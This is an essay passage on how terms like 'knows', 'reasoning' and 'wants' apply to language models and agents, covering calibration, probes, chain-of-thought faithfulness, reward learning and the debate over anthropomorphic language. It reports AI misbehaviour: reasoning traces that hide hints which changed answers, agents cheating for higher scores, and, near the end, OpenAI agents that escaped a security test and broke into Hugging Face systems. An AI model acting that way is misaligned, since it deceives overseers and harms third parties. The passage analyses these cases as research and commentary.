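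3. **People have direct acquaintance with the new thing.** Anyone who uses a computer can find out what its memory does without reasoning from human memory. Steen and colleagues mention a related idea, that a metaphor influences people only when they need it to understand the subject. Their participants may have understood crime well enough already.
4. **Few of the word's connotations are false of the new thing.** This condition is about the comparison itself, and the inference test is about what people go on to conclude from it. Most of what people know about catching viruses is also true of programs, so they can reason from the word fairly safely.
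5. **Nobody gains from the confusion.** Newspapers could sell more copies with an "electronic brain" than with a calculator, and a publisher could sell a book about genes as a book about "ourselves". If the crime experiments are right, a politician who wants more police has a reason to say "beast". The evidence for this condition comes only from the cases, because the experiments didn't test it.

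In the table, "yes" always means the condition holds. The first column of answers is about specialists, and the next four are about everyone else.

| Term | Definition decides cases | Not taken literally | Direct acquaintance | Few false connotations | Nobody gains | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer memory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Few errors about machines |
| Computer virus | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Few errors, though people still notice the metaphor |
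| Death of a star | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No known errors among astronomers; little evidence about the public |
| Heat | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Calculations work, but people treat heat as a substance |
| Electron spin | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes | Harmless among physicists; many students picture movement |
| Natural selection | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | Objections faded, but misunderstanding is common |
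| Fitness | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | Some students think of physical condition |
| Selfish gene | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Some readers, and once Dawkins, drew false conclusions about people |
| Electronic brain | No | No | No | No | No | Many people believed in thinking machines; the phrase faded |

Some of these scores are debatable. "Natural selection" gets "partly" for its connotations because breeders can only choose among animals that already exist, and natural selection has the same limit. It gets "partly" in the next column because the idea of an intelligent chooser was useful to Darwin's critics. Sellers of antivirus software profit from the fear of viruses, but not from any confusion between computer viruses and biological ones.

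Having a definition does little to distinguish the harmless terms from the misleading ones. Eight of the nine terms have one, and students or general readers still misunderstand five of those eight. A definition helps the people who use it, so physicists can use "spin" without being misled, but schoolchildren who know only the word cannot. The second and fourth conditions distinguish the terms better. The terms that cause the fewest errors have an ordinary sense that nobody would believe or connotations that are mostly true, and "memory" and "virus" have both.

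The conditions were bound to fit these nine terms fairly well, because most of them came from those terms. "Random" is a small check, since it isn't in the table. It has an exact definition and nobody gains much from confusing its meanings, but its everyday sense is easy to take literally and has several false connotations. The conditions predict that statisticians will use the word safely and that beginners will misunderstand it, which agrees with what Kaplan and her colleagues found among students. Scoring a new term before anyone knows how people will understand it would be a harder test.

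## What "knows" and "reasoning" mean when said of language models

When John Mauchly told a student that a calculating machine "doesn't know how to do algebra", he didn't need to define "know", because the machine couldn't do algebra in any sense. The definition matters for language models because they can do algebra in at least some sense. A model may answer a question correctly but get it wrong when somebody rephrases it, or write pages of working that had little to do with its answer. Researchers have proposed several technical senses of "knows" and "reasoning", and the same model can meet one and fail another.

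### Right answers in any wording

The simplest proposal is that a model knows a fact if it answers correctly and still does so when someone rewords the question. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) describes a test of this kind. Models had to answer "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Some answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. A model that does this doesn't know which thing is bigger, even though one of its answers is right. The rate of such contradictions reached 13% among production models, but was only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with reasoning switched on.

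But how much rewording should a model handle before we say it knows a fact? In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. A person who knows that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother can usually answer both questions. *Necessary-But-Not-Sufficient Benchmarks* (Bhatt, 2025) sets the strictest standard, though for reasoning. It requires a correct solution to every logically equivalent version of a problem. No finite set of questions can confirm that, and most people would fail it too. Someone who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 may get stuck on the same problem in binary, 111 × 1000.

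### Confidence that matches accuracy

We also expect people who know something to be surer of it than of their guesses. A weather forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance, and a model is calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Here are three imaginary models that each answer 100 questions and get 72 right:

| Model | Stated confidence | Right answers | Calibrated? | Brier score |
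|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% on 50 questions, 50% on the rest | 47 and 25 | Yes | 0.15 |
| B | 72% on every question | 72 | Yes | 0.20 |
| C | 90% on every question | 72 | No, 18 points too high | 0.23 |

The *Brier score* is the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. For model C it is (72 × 0.1² + 28 × 0.9²) / 100, or 0.234. Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which 28 answers are wrong. Model A's confidence separates the answers you can rely on from those that are no better than coin tosses, which is closer to knowing what you know.

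In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had models answer questions and then estimate the probability that their answers were true. The larger models were fairly well calibrated when the questions came in a suitable format, such as multiple choice. Models could also learn to predict, before answering a question, whether they would get it right, though these predictions were less reliable for unfamiliar kinds of question.

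OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that GPT-4 was well calibrated after it had learned to predict text, but less so after the further training that made it an assistant. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues partly blame the way researchers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while saying "I don't know" earns nothing. If tests deducted three points for a wrong answer, a guess with probability *p* of being right would earn *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 75%.

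### A record of what is true

Researchers can also look inside a model with a *probe*, a small program that learns to predict whether a sentence is true from the thousands of numbers the model computes while processing it. If the probe works on new sentences, the model may contain a record of which ones are true, even when its output is false. But the probe might have found something else that tends to accompany truth, such as how often people repeat a claim.

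In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four standards for calling such a record a belief. *Accuracy* means that the record should generally mark true claims as true. *Coherence* means that if it marks "Lima is in Peru" as true, it should mark "Lima is not in Peru" as false. *Uniformity* means that the same kind of record should work across all subjects, such as geography and medicine. *Use* means that the record should affect what the model does.

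Herrmann and Levinstein had reason to ask for coherence, because they had found in 2023 that probes which did well on plain statements failed on statements containing "not". To show that a model uses its record of what is true, a researcher has to change the record and see whether the output changes. Marks and Tegmark did this in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), and got models to treat simple false statements as true and true ones as false. This is good evidence that models use the record for simple statements, but it doesn't show whether they use the same record throughout a long task.

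### Shanahan's warning

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan warned his colleagues against using "knows" and "believes" too freely. If you ask a model who first walked on the Moon, it will answer "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan argued that you have really asked which words are likely to come next, given the text the model learned from. He accepted "knows" as everyday shorthand, as when we say a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed. But he thought that a model which only predicts text doesn't really know anything, partly because it can't check its words against the world.

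Shanahan has since refined this position. In a 2023 paper with two co-authors, he suggested saying that a chatbot plays the role of a character who knows things, which lets people keep the mental words without applying them directly to the model. In a 2024 note, he objected that readers had mistaken the original paper for a claim that language models are nothing but word predictors. He said he was concerned with how people use words such as "know" and had not meant to settle what models are.

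Many language-model systems can now search the web, run code and read the results, so they can check some of their statements. In the 2026 post *As our daily lives involve ever more sophisticated computers*, the computer scientist Jessica reports that the philosopher Keith Frankish still sees a difference between people and models. When people commit themselves to a statement, it guides much of what they do besides talking, while models have far less such behaviour to back up their words. But Jessica adds that nobody observes a person's "real" beliefs directly. Researchers who study decisions settle for the probabilities that people give when asked, and they can ask a model for those too.

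### "Knows" under two tests

"Knows" passes the definition test only when a writer says which definition applies. Suppose a model names the capital of Peru correctly however the question is worded, but states 99% confidence in every answer it gives, including wrong answers to other questions. The model knows the capital if knowing means answering correctly in any wording, but not if knowing also requires calibration. Researchers haven't agreed on one definition, so when they disagree about a case like this, they tend to fall back on what "know" means for people.

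For the replacement test, let "J1" stand for giving the right answer in any wording. A parent might reason that the model knows about her son's peanut allergy, so it won't put satay in his meal plan. If we replace "knows about" with "J1s", the conclusion doesn't follow, because a model that answers correctly when she asks about peanuts may not use that answer when she asks about dinner. We would expect a babysitter who knew about the allergy to consider it when planning dinner, so the parent's argument depends on the ordinary sense of "knows". The argument would work if somebody showed that the model met Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use for allergies and menus.

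The inference "It knew the answer was B, so it lied when it wrote C" fails in the same way. A probe might show that the model had a record of B, but lying also requires an intention to deceive.

### Three senses of "reasoning"

When people say that a language model reasons, they may mean any of three things:

- **Solving:** it gets right answers to problems that need many steps.
- **Tracing:** it produces a reasoning trace before its final answer.
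- **Valid process:** it reaches the answer by valid steps, and those steps cause the answer.

The name "reasoning model" usually refers to tracing. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) introduces these models as ones that "show their working". We often expect all three when a person shows us a calculation, so we can easily assume that a model that does one also does the others.

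Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, used mazes to separate them. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on mazes that each came with a log of a search by the standard method A* and the resulting path. A* keeps one list of squares to examine and another of squares it has dealt with. At each step, it examines the square with the lowest *g* + *h*, where *g* is the distance travelled and *h* is an estimate of the distance left. A program can check the log of an A* search line by line, which is much harder to do with pages of English.

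Models trained on correct logs sometimes found the right path after writing an invalid log. Valmeekam and colleagues then trained other models on swapped logs, pairing each maze with the log of a search through a different maze. These models found paths at least as well as the models trained on correct logs. Accuracy fell only when the training data mixed correct and swapped logs.

A model trained on swapped logs solves the maze and writes a trace, but the trace is useless as a derivation of the path. Compare it with three other systems:

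| System | Solving | Tracing | Valid process |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* search program | Yes, for mazes | Yes, if it keeps a log | Yes |
| The canary program of arrows | Short chains only | No | Yes |
| Maze model trained on swapped logs | Yes, for mazes | Yes | Not by the steps in its trace |
| OpenAI's model that solved open mathematical problems | Yes | Yes, mostly unpublished | Unknown |

The maze models did only one task, and general language models may use their traces differently. But the experiment shows that a model can benefit from writing a trace even if the trace makes no sense as an argument.

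### Are traces thoughts?

In *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) urge researchers to stop calling the text a model produces before its final answer "thoughts". (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes.) They criticise the description of an "aha moment" in DeepSeek R1's output, which its developers had reported as an impressive sign of insight. A person who says "aha" has usually just realised something, but Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a model has no such inner state to report. They say that when a model produces "aha", the only change before its next calculation is one more token in the text.

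That reply goes too far. Something in the model's calculations made "aha" a likely next word, and only research on those calculations could show whether it resembled a realisation. But Kambhampati and colleagues are right that the word is poor evidence of one, because human writing is full of people saying "aha" when they solve problems.

Their evidence about usefulness is stronger. An early version of R1 mixed English and Chinese in its traces. When the developers trained it to write more readable ones, its accuracy fell. In another experiment, models trained on incorrect traces paired with correct answers did better than models trained on correct traces. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a trace works as an addition to the prompt:

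P(correct answer | task + added text) > P(correct answer | task)

The text a model writes before its answer only has to make a correct answer more likely. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati compares this to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory. The article also describes a 2024 study in which strings of dots could work in place of readable text. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees with Kambhampati in the article, saying that the company's model reasons "like a human would".

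### Does the trace show what produced the answer?

A trace is *faithful* if it reflects what led to the answer. Researchers usually test this by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint influenced it, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions the hint. In Anthropic's 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%.

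In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. In 41,832 runs, the hints changed 10,276 answers. The share of traces with an acknowledgment of the hint's influence ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on how developers had trained a model than on its size. It also varied with the kind of hint, and was only 53.9% when the hint was the user's opinion.

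These figures also depend on how researchers classify the cases. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between studies may not be meaningful. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who reads only the answers will miss many of them.

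Other researchers alter the trace itself. Quanta Magazine reports a 2025 study in which 30–60% of the steps had "minimal causal impact" on answers to mathematical questions, and removing half the steps barely hurt performance. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that such models are mostly robust to changes in their traces. This could mean that a model doesn't use its trace, or that it detects a damaged step and repairs it, as a careful person would.

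Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, published in November, measure faithfulness step by step. Imagine a trace with three lines: the train leaves at 9:40, the journey takes 35 minutes, and the train has a buffet car. The answer, 10:15, follows from the first two lines. Liu and colleagues estimate how much the model's predictions depend on earlier lines and split the total, *D*, into two parts:

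*D* = *D*₁ + *D*₂

*D*₂ is the dependence on lines that logically support what comes next, and *D*₁ is the extra dependence on everything else. If the total dependence, *D*, were 10 bits and 2 of them came from the line about the buffet car, the unfaithful share, *D*₁/*D*, would be 20%. In the experiments, answers with a larger unfaithful share tended to be more uncertain, but the share's link with correctness was weak or inconsistent. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the trace shows how the model reached it.

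Training may make this worse. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites research in which rewarding models only for correct answers made traces 10–14 points less faithful without changing accuracy. An unfaithful trace can still be useful. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that people monitoring models for dangerous behaviour need traces that tend to reveal it, and that such traces are easier to get than a complete record of the model's calculations.

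### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking*, published by Apple researchers in June 2025, tested reasoning models on increasingly difficult puzzles. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so seven discs need 127 moves and ten need 1,023. Beyond a certain size, the models' accuracy fell to zero, even when the researchers supplied the method. The models also wrote shorter reasoning traces for the hardest puzzles.

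Alex Lawsen answered within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with a language model as co-author. Listing every move of a large puzzle could take more text than the models were allowed to write, and some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Models did well when Lawsen asked them to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi instead of listing the moves.

A low rate of slips could also cause a steep fall in accuracy. If a model makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time, it will complete 127 moves without an error about 88% of the time, but 1,023 moves only about 36% of the time. A person with the same error rate might still understand the puzzle. Slips would not explain the shorter traces, though.

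Interconnects' *The rise of reasoning machines* objects more generally that individual failures can't prove that a system can't reason. Bubeck told Quanta that Apple's results came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. If he is right, Apple had found a limit on what those models could solve. But Apple's paper still raises a good question about how the models reached their answers, because a system that applied the method exactly would not fail just because the puzzle was bigger.

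### Reasoning as following rules exactly

Lawrence and Maasch (2025), in *Position*, subtitled "Beyond Reasoning Zombies", define reasoning entirely by its process. A reasoner starts with some beliefs, receives evidence, and applies a rule to get new beliefs:

*B*ₜ₊₁ = *r*(*B*ₜ, *E*ₜ₊₁)

Here *B*ₜ is what the reasoner believes at step *t*, *E*ₜ₊₁ is the evidence available at the next step and *r* is the rule. A step is *valid* if it applies the rule exactly. A system that produces reasoning-like output without such a process is a *reasoning zombie*. Lawrence and Maasch don't claim to know whether today's models are reasoning zombies, but they ask researchers and marketers not to use the word "reasoning" for any process that doesn't meet this standard.

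By this definition, the 1970s-style canary program reasons, because it applies its rule exactly every time. A system that chose its rules at random would also qualify, since Lawrence and Maasch treat the choice of rule as a separate matter, but a language model that solved a famous problem might not qualify. This seems odd only if "reasoning" is meant as praise. A bigger difficulty is that applying the definition to a large model requires finding the rules it follows internally.

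Other papers use different criteria for reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) follows the philosopher John Locke in defining reasoning as a search for intermediate ideas, and holds that the search should adapt to the difficulty of the problem. The maze models do badly by this standard. When Kambhampati and colleagues tested one on a space with no walls, it often wrote an extremely long trace and still failed. *Language and Thought* (2025) judges reasoning by task performance and credits language models with stronger general reasoning than any other AI systems. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) counts what reasoning models do as a limited part of human reasoning.

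### What the mathematical results support

Language models' achievements in mathematics now go far beyond Apple's puzzles. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, which has no precedent in the history of science. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

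These results establish reasoning in the sense of solving, because no one can prove the Riemann hypothesis in a single step and the answers were not available to copy. They provide much less evidence about tracing, because the companies publish few traces. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 of the approximately 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Only ten came with any account of the model's attempts, and those were compressed summaries that OpenAI called "reasoning traces".

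When a model writes a proof that passes checking, the steps are valid. *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023) defines reasoning roughly as drawing conclusions and justifying them, so by its definition the model has reasoned. Lawrence and Maasch don't consider a proof enough, because it shows that a conclusion follows from its premises but not how anyone found it. Mathematicians often guess a result first and prove it later, and their published papers leave out the guesses.

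Kambhampati hypothesises that models do something between matching patterns and reasoning, which he calls "approximate retrieval". This is hard to test from the results alone. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), for example, Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. That could be retrieval, but Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative" and remarked that mathematicians too are said to have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again.

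### Does reasoning need somebody to do it?

Some people would deny that a model reasons, no matter how many theorems it proves. The philosopher Rebecca Lowe argues in *Why we should be talking about zombie reasoning*, published in The Pursuit of Liberalism, that reasoning in the ordinary sense requires conscious experience, and that AI systems have none.

The best argument for this view begins with what happens when you reason. Suppose you conclude that a shop is shut because it is Sunday. You see that the day supports your conclusion, rather than just having one thought after another, and you can reconsider if you remember that this shop opens on Sundays. Lowe imagines an evil scientist who removes your self-awareness for five minutes and manipulates your brain into producing a neat set of conclusions. If you wouldn't say that *you* had reasoned, then reasoning must involve more than producing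 the right conclusions. Lowe adds that we blame people for acting on their reasoning, as when somebody thinks over a murder and then commits it, and it would make no sense to blame something that hadn't deliberated. The mathematical results don't affect this argument, because a proof isn't evidence for or against experience.

A reader who replied to Lowe made two good objections. First, the scientist in Lowe's example takes over your thinking as well as removing your awareness, so the example can't show which of the two matters. Second, we have no access to other people's experience, yet we correctly conclude from what they say and do that they reason. If a being could behave exactly like a person and experience nothing, then for all you know everyone else is like that.

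Lowe's account may well describe what many people mean by "reasoning", but it would make a poor technical definition because researchers have no agreed way to find out whether a model has experiences. It also concerns a different question. Lawrence and Maasch call a system a zombie if it lacks a valid process, whereas Lowe uses the word for a system that lacks an inner life. The canary program has a valid process and, presumably, no inner life, so it is a zombie only in Lowe's sense.

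### "Reasoning" under two tests

Across AI research, "reasoning" fails the definition test. Each definition settles some cases, but different definitions lead to conflicting conclusions about the same model, and researchers often use the word without choosing one. Chalmers recommends testing how much of a dispute is about words by dropping the disputed word and seeing what disagreement is left. If Kambhampati and Bubeck both stopped using the word "reasoning", they would agree that models solve hard problems but still disagree about whether the steps in a trace lead to the answer in the way they appear to. That disagreement is factual, and experiments can settle it.

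When said of a language model, "reasoning" can mean solving problems that need many steps, writing a trace of intermediate steps, or reaching an answer by valid steps that cause it. Some arguments still hold when the word is replaced with the meaning intended. For example, models that write a trace often solve more problems than models that don't, so it makes sense to let a model write one before it answers.

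Other arguments depend on "reasoning" changing its meaning partway through. Suppose a bank uses a model to assess loans, and a manager says, "It's good at reasoning, and its reasoning never mentions the applicant's address, so the address made no difference." With the labels, this becomes, "It's good at P1, and its P2 text never mentions the address, so the address made no difference." The conclusion would follow only if the trace were a complete record of P3, but the hint experiments show that a trace can omit something that changed the answer. The manager could find out more by changing the address and running the application again.

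## What "wants" means when said of AI agents

A bank can test whether an applicant's address affected a model's answer by changing the address. It is less clear how to test whether an *AI agent*, a language model that takes actions such as running code or sending messages, wants to finish its task. Some people would obstruct the agent and see whether it looked for a way round. Others think no behaviour could settle the question, because wanting something is partly a feeling.

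### From lack to desire

The word "want" was applied to objects before it meant desire, unlike "selfish", which described people first and genes later. According to Cheung's *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, "want" entered English in the thirteenth century from the Old Norse *vanta*, "to lack". In 1711 *The Spectator* still described a whip that "wanted a lash to it". From the fifteenth century, "want" could also mean "need", as it still does in "the motor wants a tune-up". The sense of desire dates only from the eighteenth century.

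The older senses of "want" would cause no trouble with AI. An agent without a network connection wants one in the sense of lacking it, as the whip wanted a lash. But people who say that an agent wants to pass a test mean desire, or something like desire without the feeling. "Agent" is ambiguous too, since it covers both cleaning agents and people who make their own choices. Cheung points out that anyone who hears both words in their human senses can easily go on to think of consciousness.

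### Gowers takes the feeling out

In January 2025 the mathematician Timothy Gowers argued, in a conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, that AI could not want to kill us all unless it had wants, and that it was not clear it had any. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he now thinks such objections have well-known answers. He defines wants as "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims", where the aims result from training, rather than as felt urges. He puts the probability that AI has wants in this sense at "basically 100%".

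Like Dawkins's definition of "selfish", this definition leaves out feelings, but it is less exact. A biologist can count a gene's copies, while two people may disagree about when it is "reasonable" to see an aim. An agent that tries six ways round an obstacle is an easy case. A trained spam filter is harder, because its behaviour fulfils the aim of catching spam, yet few people would say that it wants to.

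It also makes the claim that AI has wants weaker than it sounds. Cheung sets out Gowers's argument as a chain of probabilities:

P(doom) = P(*A* | *K*, *W*) × P(*K* | *W*) × P(*W*)

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of AI wanting to kill us is 6%, and that an AI could want this only if it had stable aims that it kept from one task to the next. If "wants" covers any behaviour that seems to have an aim, the chance that AI has wants is about 100%, and the chance that it wants to kill us, given that it has wants, is 6%. If "wants" means having stable aims, those two chances might be 20% and 30%, which also multiply to 6%. Somebody who took the 100% from the first definition and the 30% from the second would get 30%, five times the correct figure. A definition of "want" prevents this mistake only if people keep to it through the whole argument.

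### What ChatGPT wants, and which ChatGPT

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have written a paper on what ChatGPT wants, and they don't think they have weakened the word's meaning. Goldstein summarised their view, *objective interpretationism*, in a reply on the pauldfr Substack. On this view, tectonic plates are real because the best geological theory needs them to explain its data. In psychology the data are behaviour, so a system has desires if the best theory of its behaviour includes them. The desires needn't correspond to any particular structure inside the system.

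Goldstein and Lederman hold that desires that explain behaviour are as real as tectonic plates. This goes further than the intentional stance, on which we treat a system as having desires because doing so helps us predict it. The blogger they were answering reasonably objected that we believe in plates as things that cause earthquakes. Geologists can also measure the plates moving. If a desire needn't be anything in particular inside the system, it is harder to say what causes the behaviour.

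Goldstein also thinks that each conversation with a model is a separate agent with its own desires, and that people often mistakenly look for a single set of desires belonging to the whole model. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, likewise identifies the agent with the memory of one conversation, but credits it only with "quasi-desires". Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that Chalmers stipulated the "quasi-" terms and did not offer them as a theory of real desire. The terms let people discuss what an agent will do while still disagreeing about its mind.

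A desire can explain behaviour only if the behaviour is fairly stable. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* looks for internal representations and consistent dispositions to act, and leaves open whether models have such dispositions.

### "Reward" and the step to wanting it

Developers train many agents by *reinforcement learning*. The program tries something, a score called the "reward" measures how well it did, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Cheung reasons that a model trained with a reward gets very good at obtaining it, and therefore wants it in Gowers's sense.

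The AI researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, attacked that step in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner's example is a robot that gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin. In a very simple robot, the chance *p* of picking up a piece of rubbish could depend on one stored number, *θ*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*θ*))

When the robot picks something up and the trainer gives it a reward *R*, a standard training rule changes the number to

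*θ* + *αR*(1 − *p*)

where *α* sets the size of the change. Suppose that *θ* starts at 0, so *p* is 50%, and that *α* and *R* are both 1. One rewarded pick-up raises *p* to 62%, and a second raises it to 71%. The reward has changed the robot's habits, but nothing in the calculation requires the robot to notice the reward, expect it or enjoy it.

Turner in effect applies the replacement test by replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater". People are usually glad to get a reward, so the word makes it natural to suppose that the robot wants one. The new term leaves the numbers the same but gives no such reason to suppose that the robot wants its cognition updated.

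While the robot does its job well, nobody can tell from outside whether it wants the reward or a tidy room, because it gets both together. To separate the two, Turner proposes calling an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers the reward without the finished task to the finished task without the reward. A reward optimizer that could reach the trainer's button would press it and leave the rubbish on the floor. A robot that wanted the room tidy would have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons. Turner also points out that evolution selected our ancestors for leaving many copies of their genes, yet it did not produce people who care about that above all.

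In 2025 Turner took back part of this. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning may strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there. Turner accepted this and wrote that the question is empirical. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports a broader objection from the writer Gwern, who argued that many learning algorithms do make reward the target. Agents that cheat for a higher score are some evidence for Gwern's view, although an agent that only wanted to pass the test might also cheat. Some agents trained with reward may therefore want reward, but the word "reward" alone doesn't justify that conclusion.

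*Dreams of AI alignment* (Turner, 2024) applies McDermott's advice about names to a longer list of words, including "agent", "incentivized" and "power-seeking", and estimates that such words wasted about 3,000 hours of Turner's life. Readers agreed that the words are suggestive but did not agree that the case for AI risk depends on them. One said that an argument by the researcher Ajeya Cotra would stand "totally fine" with "reward" replaced by "thing that resulted in reinforcement". Turner thought that singling out particular long-term goals would be harder to justify without the word "reward". Another reader proposed criticising arguments instead of vocabulary, because unpacking a word can show the mistake to anyone who has reasoned badly from it.

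### Do flies decide?

Gowers and Turner take human wanting as the standard and ask how much of it a machine has. The philosopher Carrie Figdor questions that standard in *Pieces of Mind* (2018). Biologists write that plants decide, and neuroscientists that a neuron "prefers" vertical lines if it fires most when the animal sees them. Figdor argues that such phrases are literal, whereas philosophers have tended to treat them as nonsense, metaphors or technical terms with their own meaning. She also argues that science is revising what the words mean when applied to people, much as astronomers have revised what counts as a planet.

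Part of her case rests on mathematical models that fit very different creatures. In the *drift-diffusion model* of a choice between two options, evidence adds up at an average rate *v* in favour of the right answer while noise pushes the total up and down. The decision comes when the total reaches a limit, *a*, on one side or the other. With a standard amount of noise, the chance of choosing correctly is

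1 / (1 + *e*^(−2*av*))

In the drift-diffusion model, if the decision threshold *a* is 1 and the evidence is clear (*v* = 1), the chance of choosing correctly is 88%. If the evidence is half as strong, the chance is 73%, and the decision takes about a fifth longer on average. Psychologists developed the model for people, and biologists later found that it also fits fruit flies choosing between smells. Like people, flies are slower and make more mistakes when the options are close. Figdor sees no reason to say that only the people are really deciding.

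Her argument would extend to AI agents only if someone showed that a good model of how people want things also describes how agents behave. Even then, many would object that desire without feeling is a different thing. *Why LLMs are Not Sentient* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that states can be good or bad only for a system that has to keep itself going, as an organism does by feeding and repairing itself. On this view, feelings evolved to register those states, and a language model has nothing comparable to register. *What Do LLMs Want?*, Federal Reserve research by Cook, Modig and colleagues, states that language models "don't actually want anything: they aren't sentient", then studies what the models prefer.

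Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, argues that AI agents have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, but that people have imposed them from outside, while living things have purposes of their own. This distinction doesn't rely on feelings. Shea also doesn't think it depends on being made of flesh, and sees tiny hints that AI could develop its own purposes.

People can want something without feeling anything at the time, because a woman who is asleep still wants her daughter to pass an exam. Those who think desire depends on feeling can reply that this counts as a desire because she will be pleased or disappointed when she hears the result. That fairly describes what most people mean by "wants", but it doesn't help us predict what an AI agent will do, since an aim that nobody feels could still direct its actions.

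### The argument over Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test got out of the test environment, cooperated with one another and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel later wrote a "plain English" account that spread widely. According to Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, he told the story as the rise and fall of three "civilizations" and called two of the leading agents Philip and Alexander.

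The economist Christian Catalini replied that "the model did not want to escape" and that such language "points attention at the wrong problem". AI companies are in a race, and security slows them down. Readers who think that the agents wanted to escape will ask how to give agents better desires, instead of asking why OpenAI's containment was weak and who decided to run the test anyway. The neuroscientist Anil Seth agreed that Patel's framing could distract from lax containment, and also worried that people would conclude that the agents were conscious and deserved legal rights.

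Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, extended the complaint to the industry, where he thinks people read an intention into whatever a model does. One of his examples is Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who believed the models attacked Hugging Face as part of a strategy to understand how they would be graded. A few months earlier, Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026), in *Reify This*, had criticised a related habit among researchers who study the insides of models. They call it *reification*, which means treating an abstraction or a statistical pattern as a concrete thing. Calling a group of agents a "civilization" is open to the same criticism, because the word makes a large number of messages seem like one thing that acts.

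Patel answered that such behaviour is "impossible to make sense of" without ideas such as intention and motivation. More than a thousand agents had organised themselves into hierarchies, and some had knowingly given up their own chances for the sake of the group. Patel would not hesitate to call an alien species that did this a civilization.

Goedecke (2026) made the most careful case for Patel's side in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*. He argued that people who think of agents as human-like can predict them better than people who think of them as programs repeating patterns in text. He doesn't claim that agents are conscious. We say that Amazon "wants" something even if nobody who works there feels that want, and that Hamlet wants justice even though he is only words on a page. Similarly, "Stockfish is trying to protect its king" explains a chess program's move better than "Stockfish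 is multiplying floating-point numbers".

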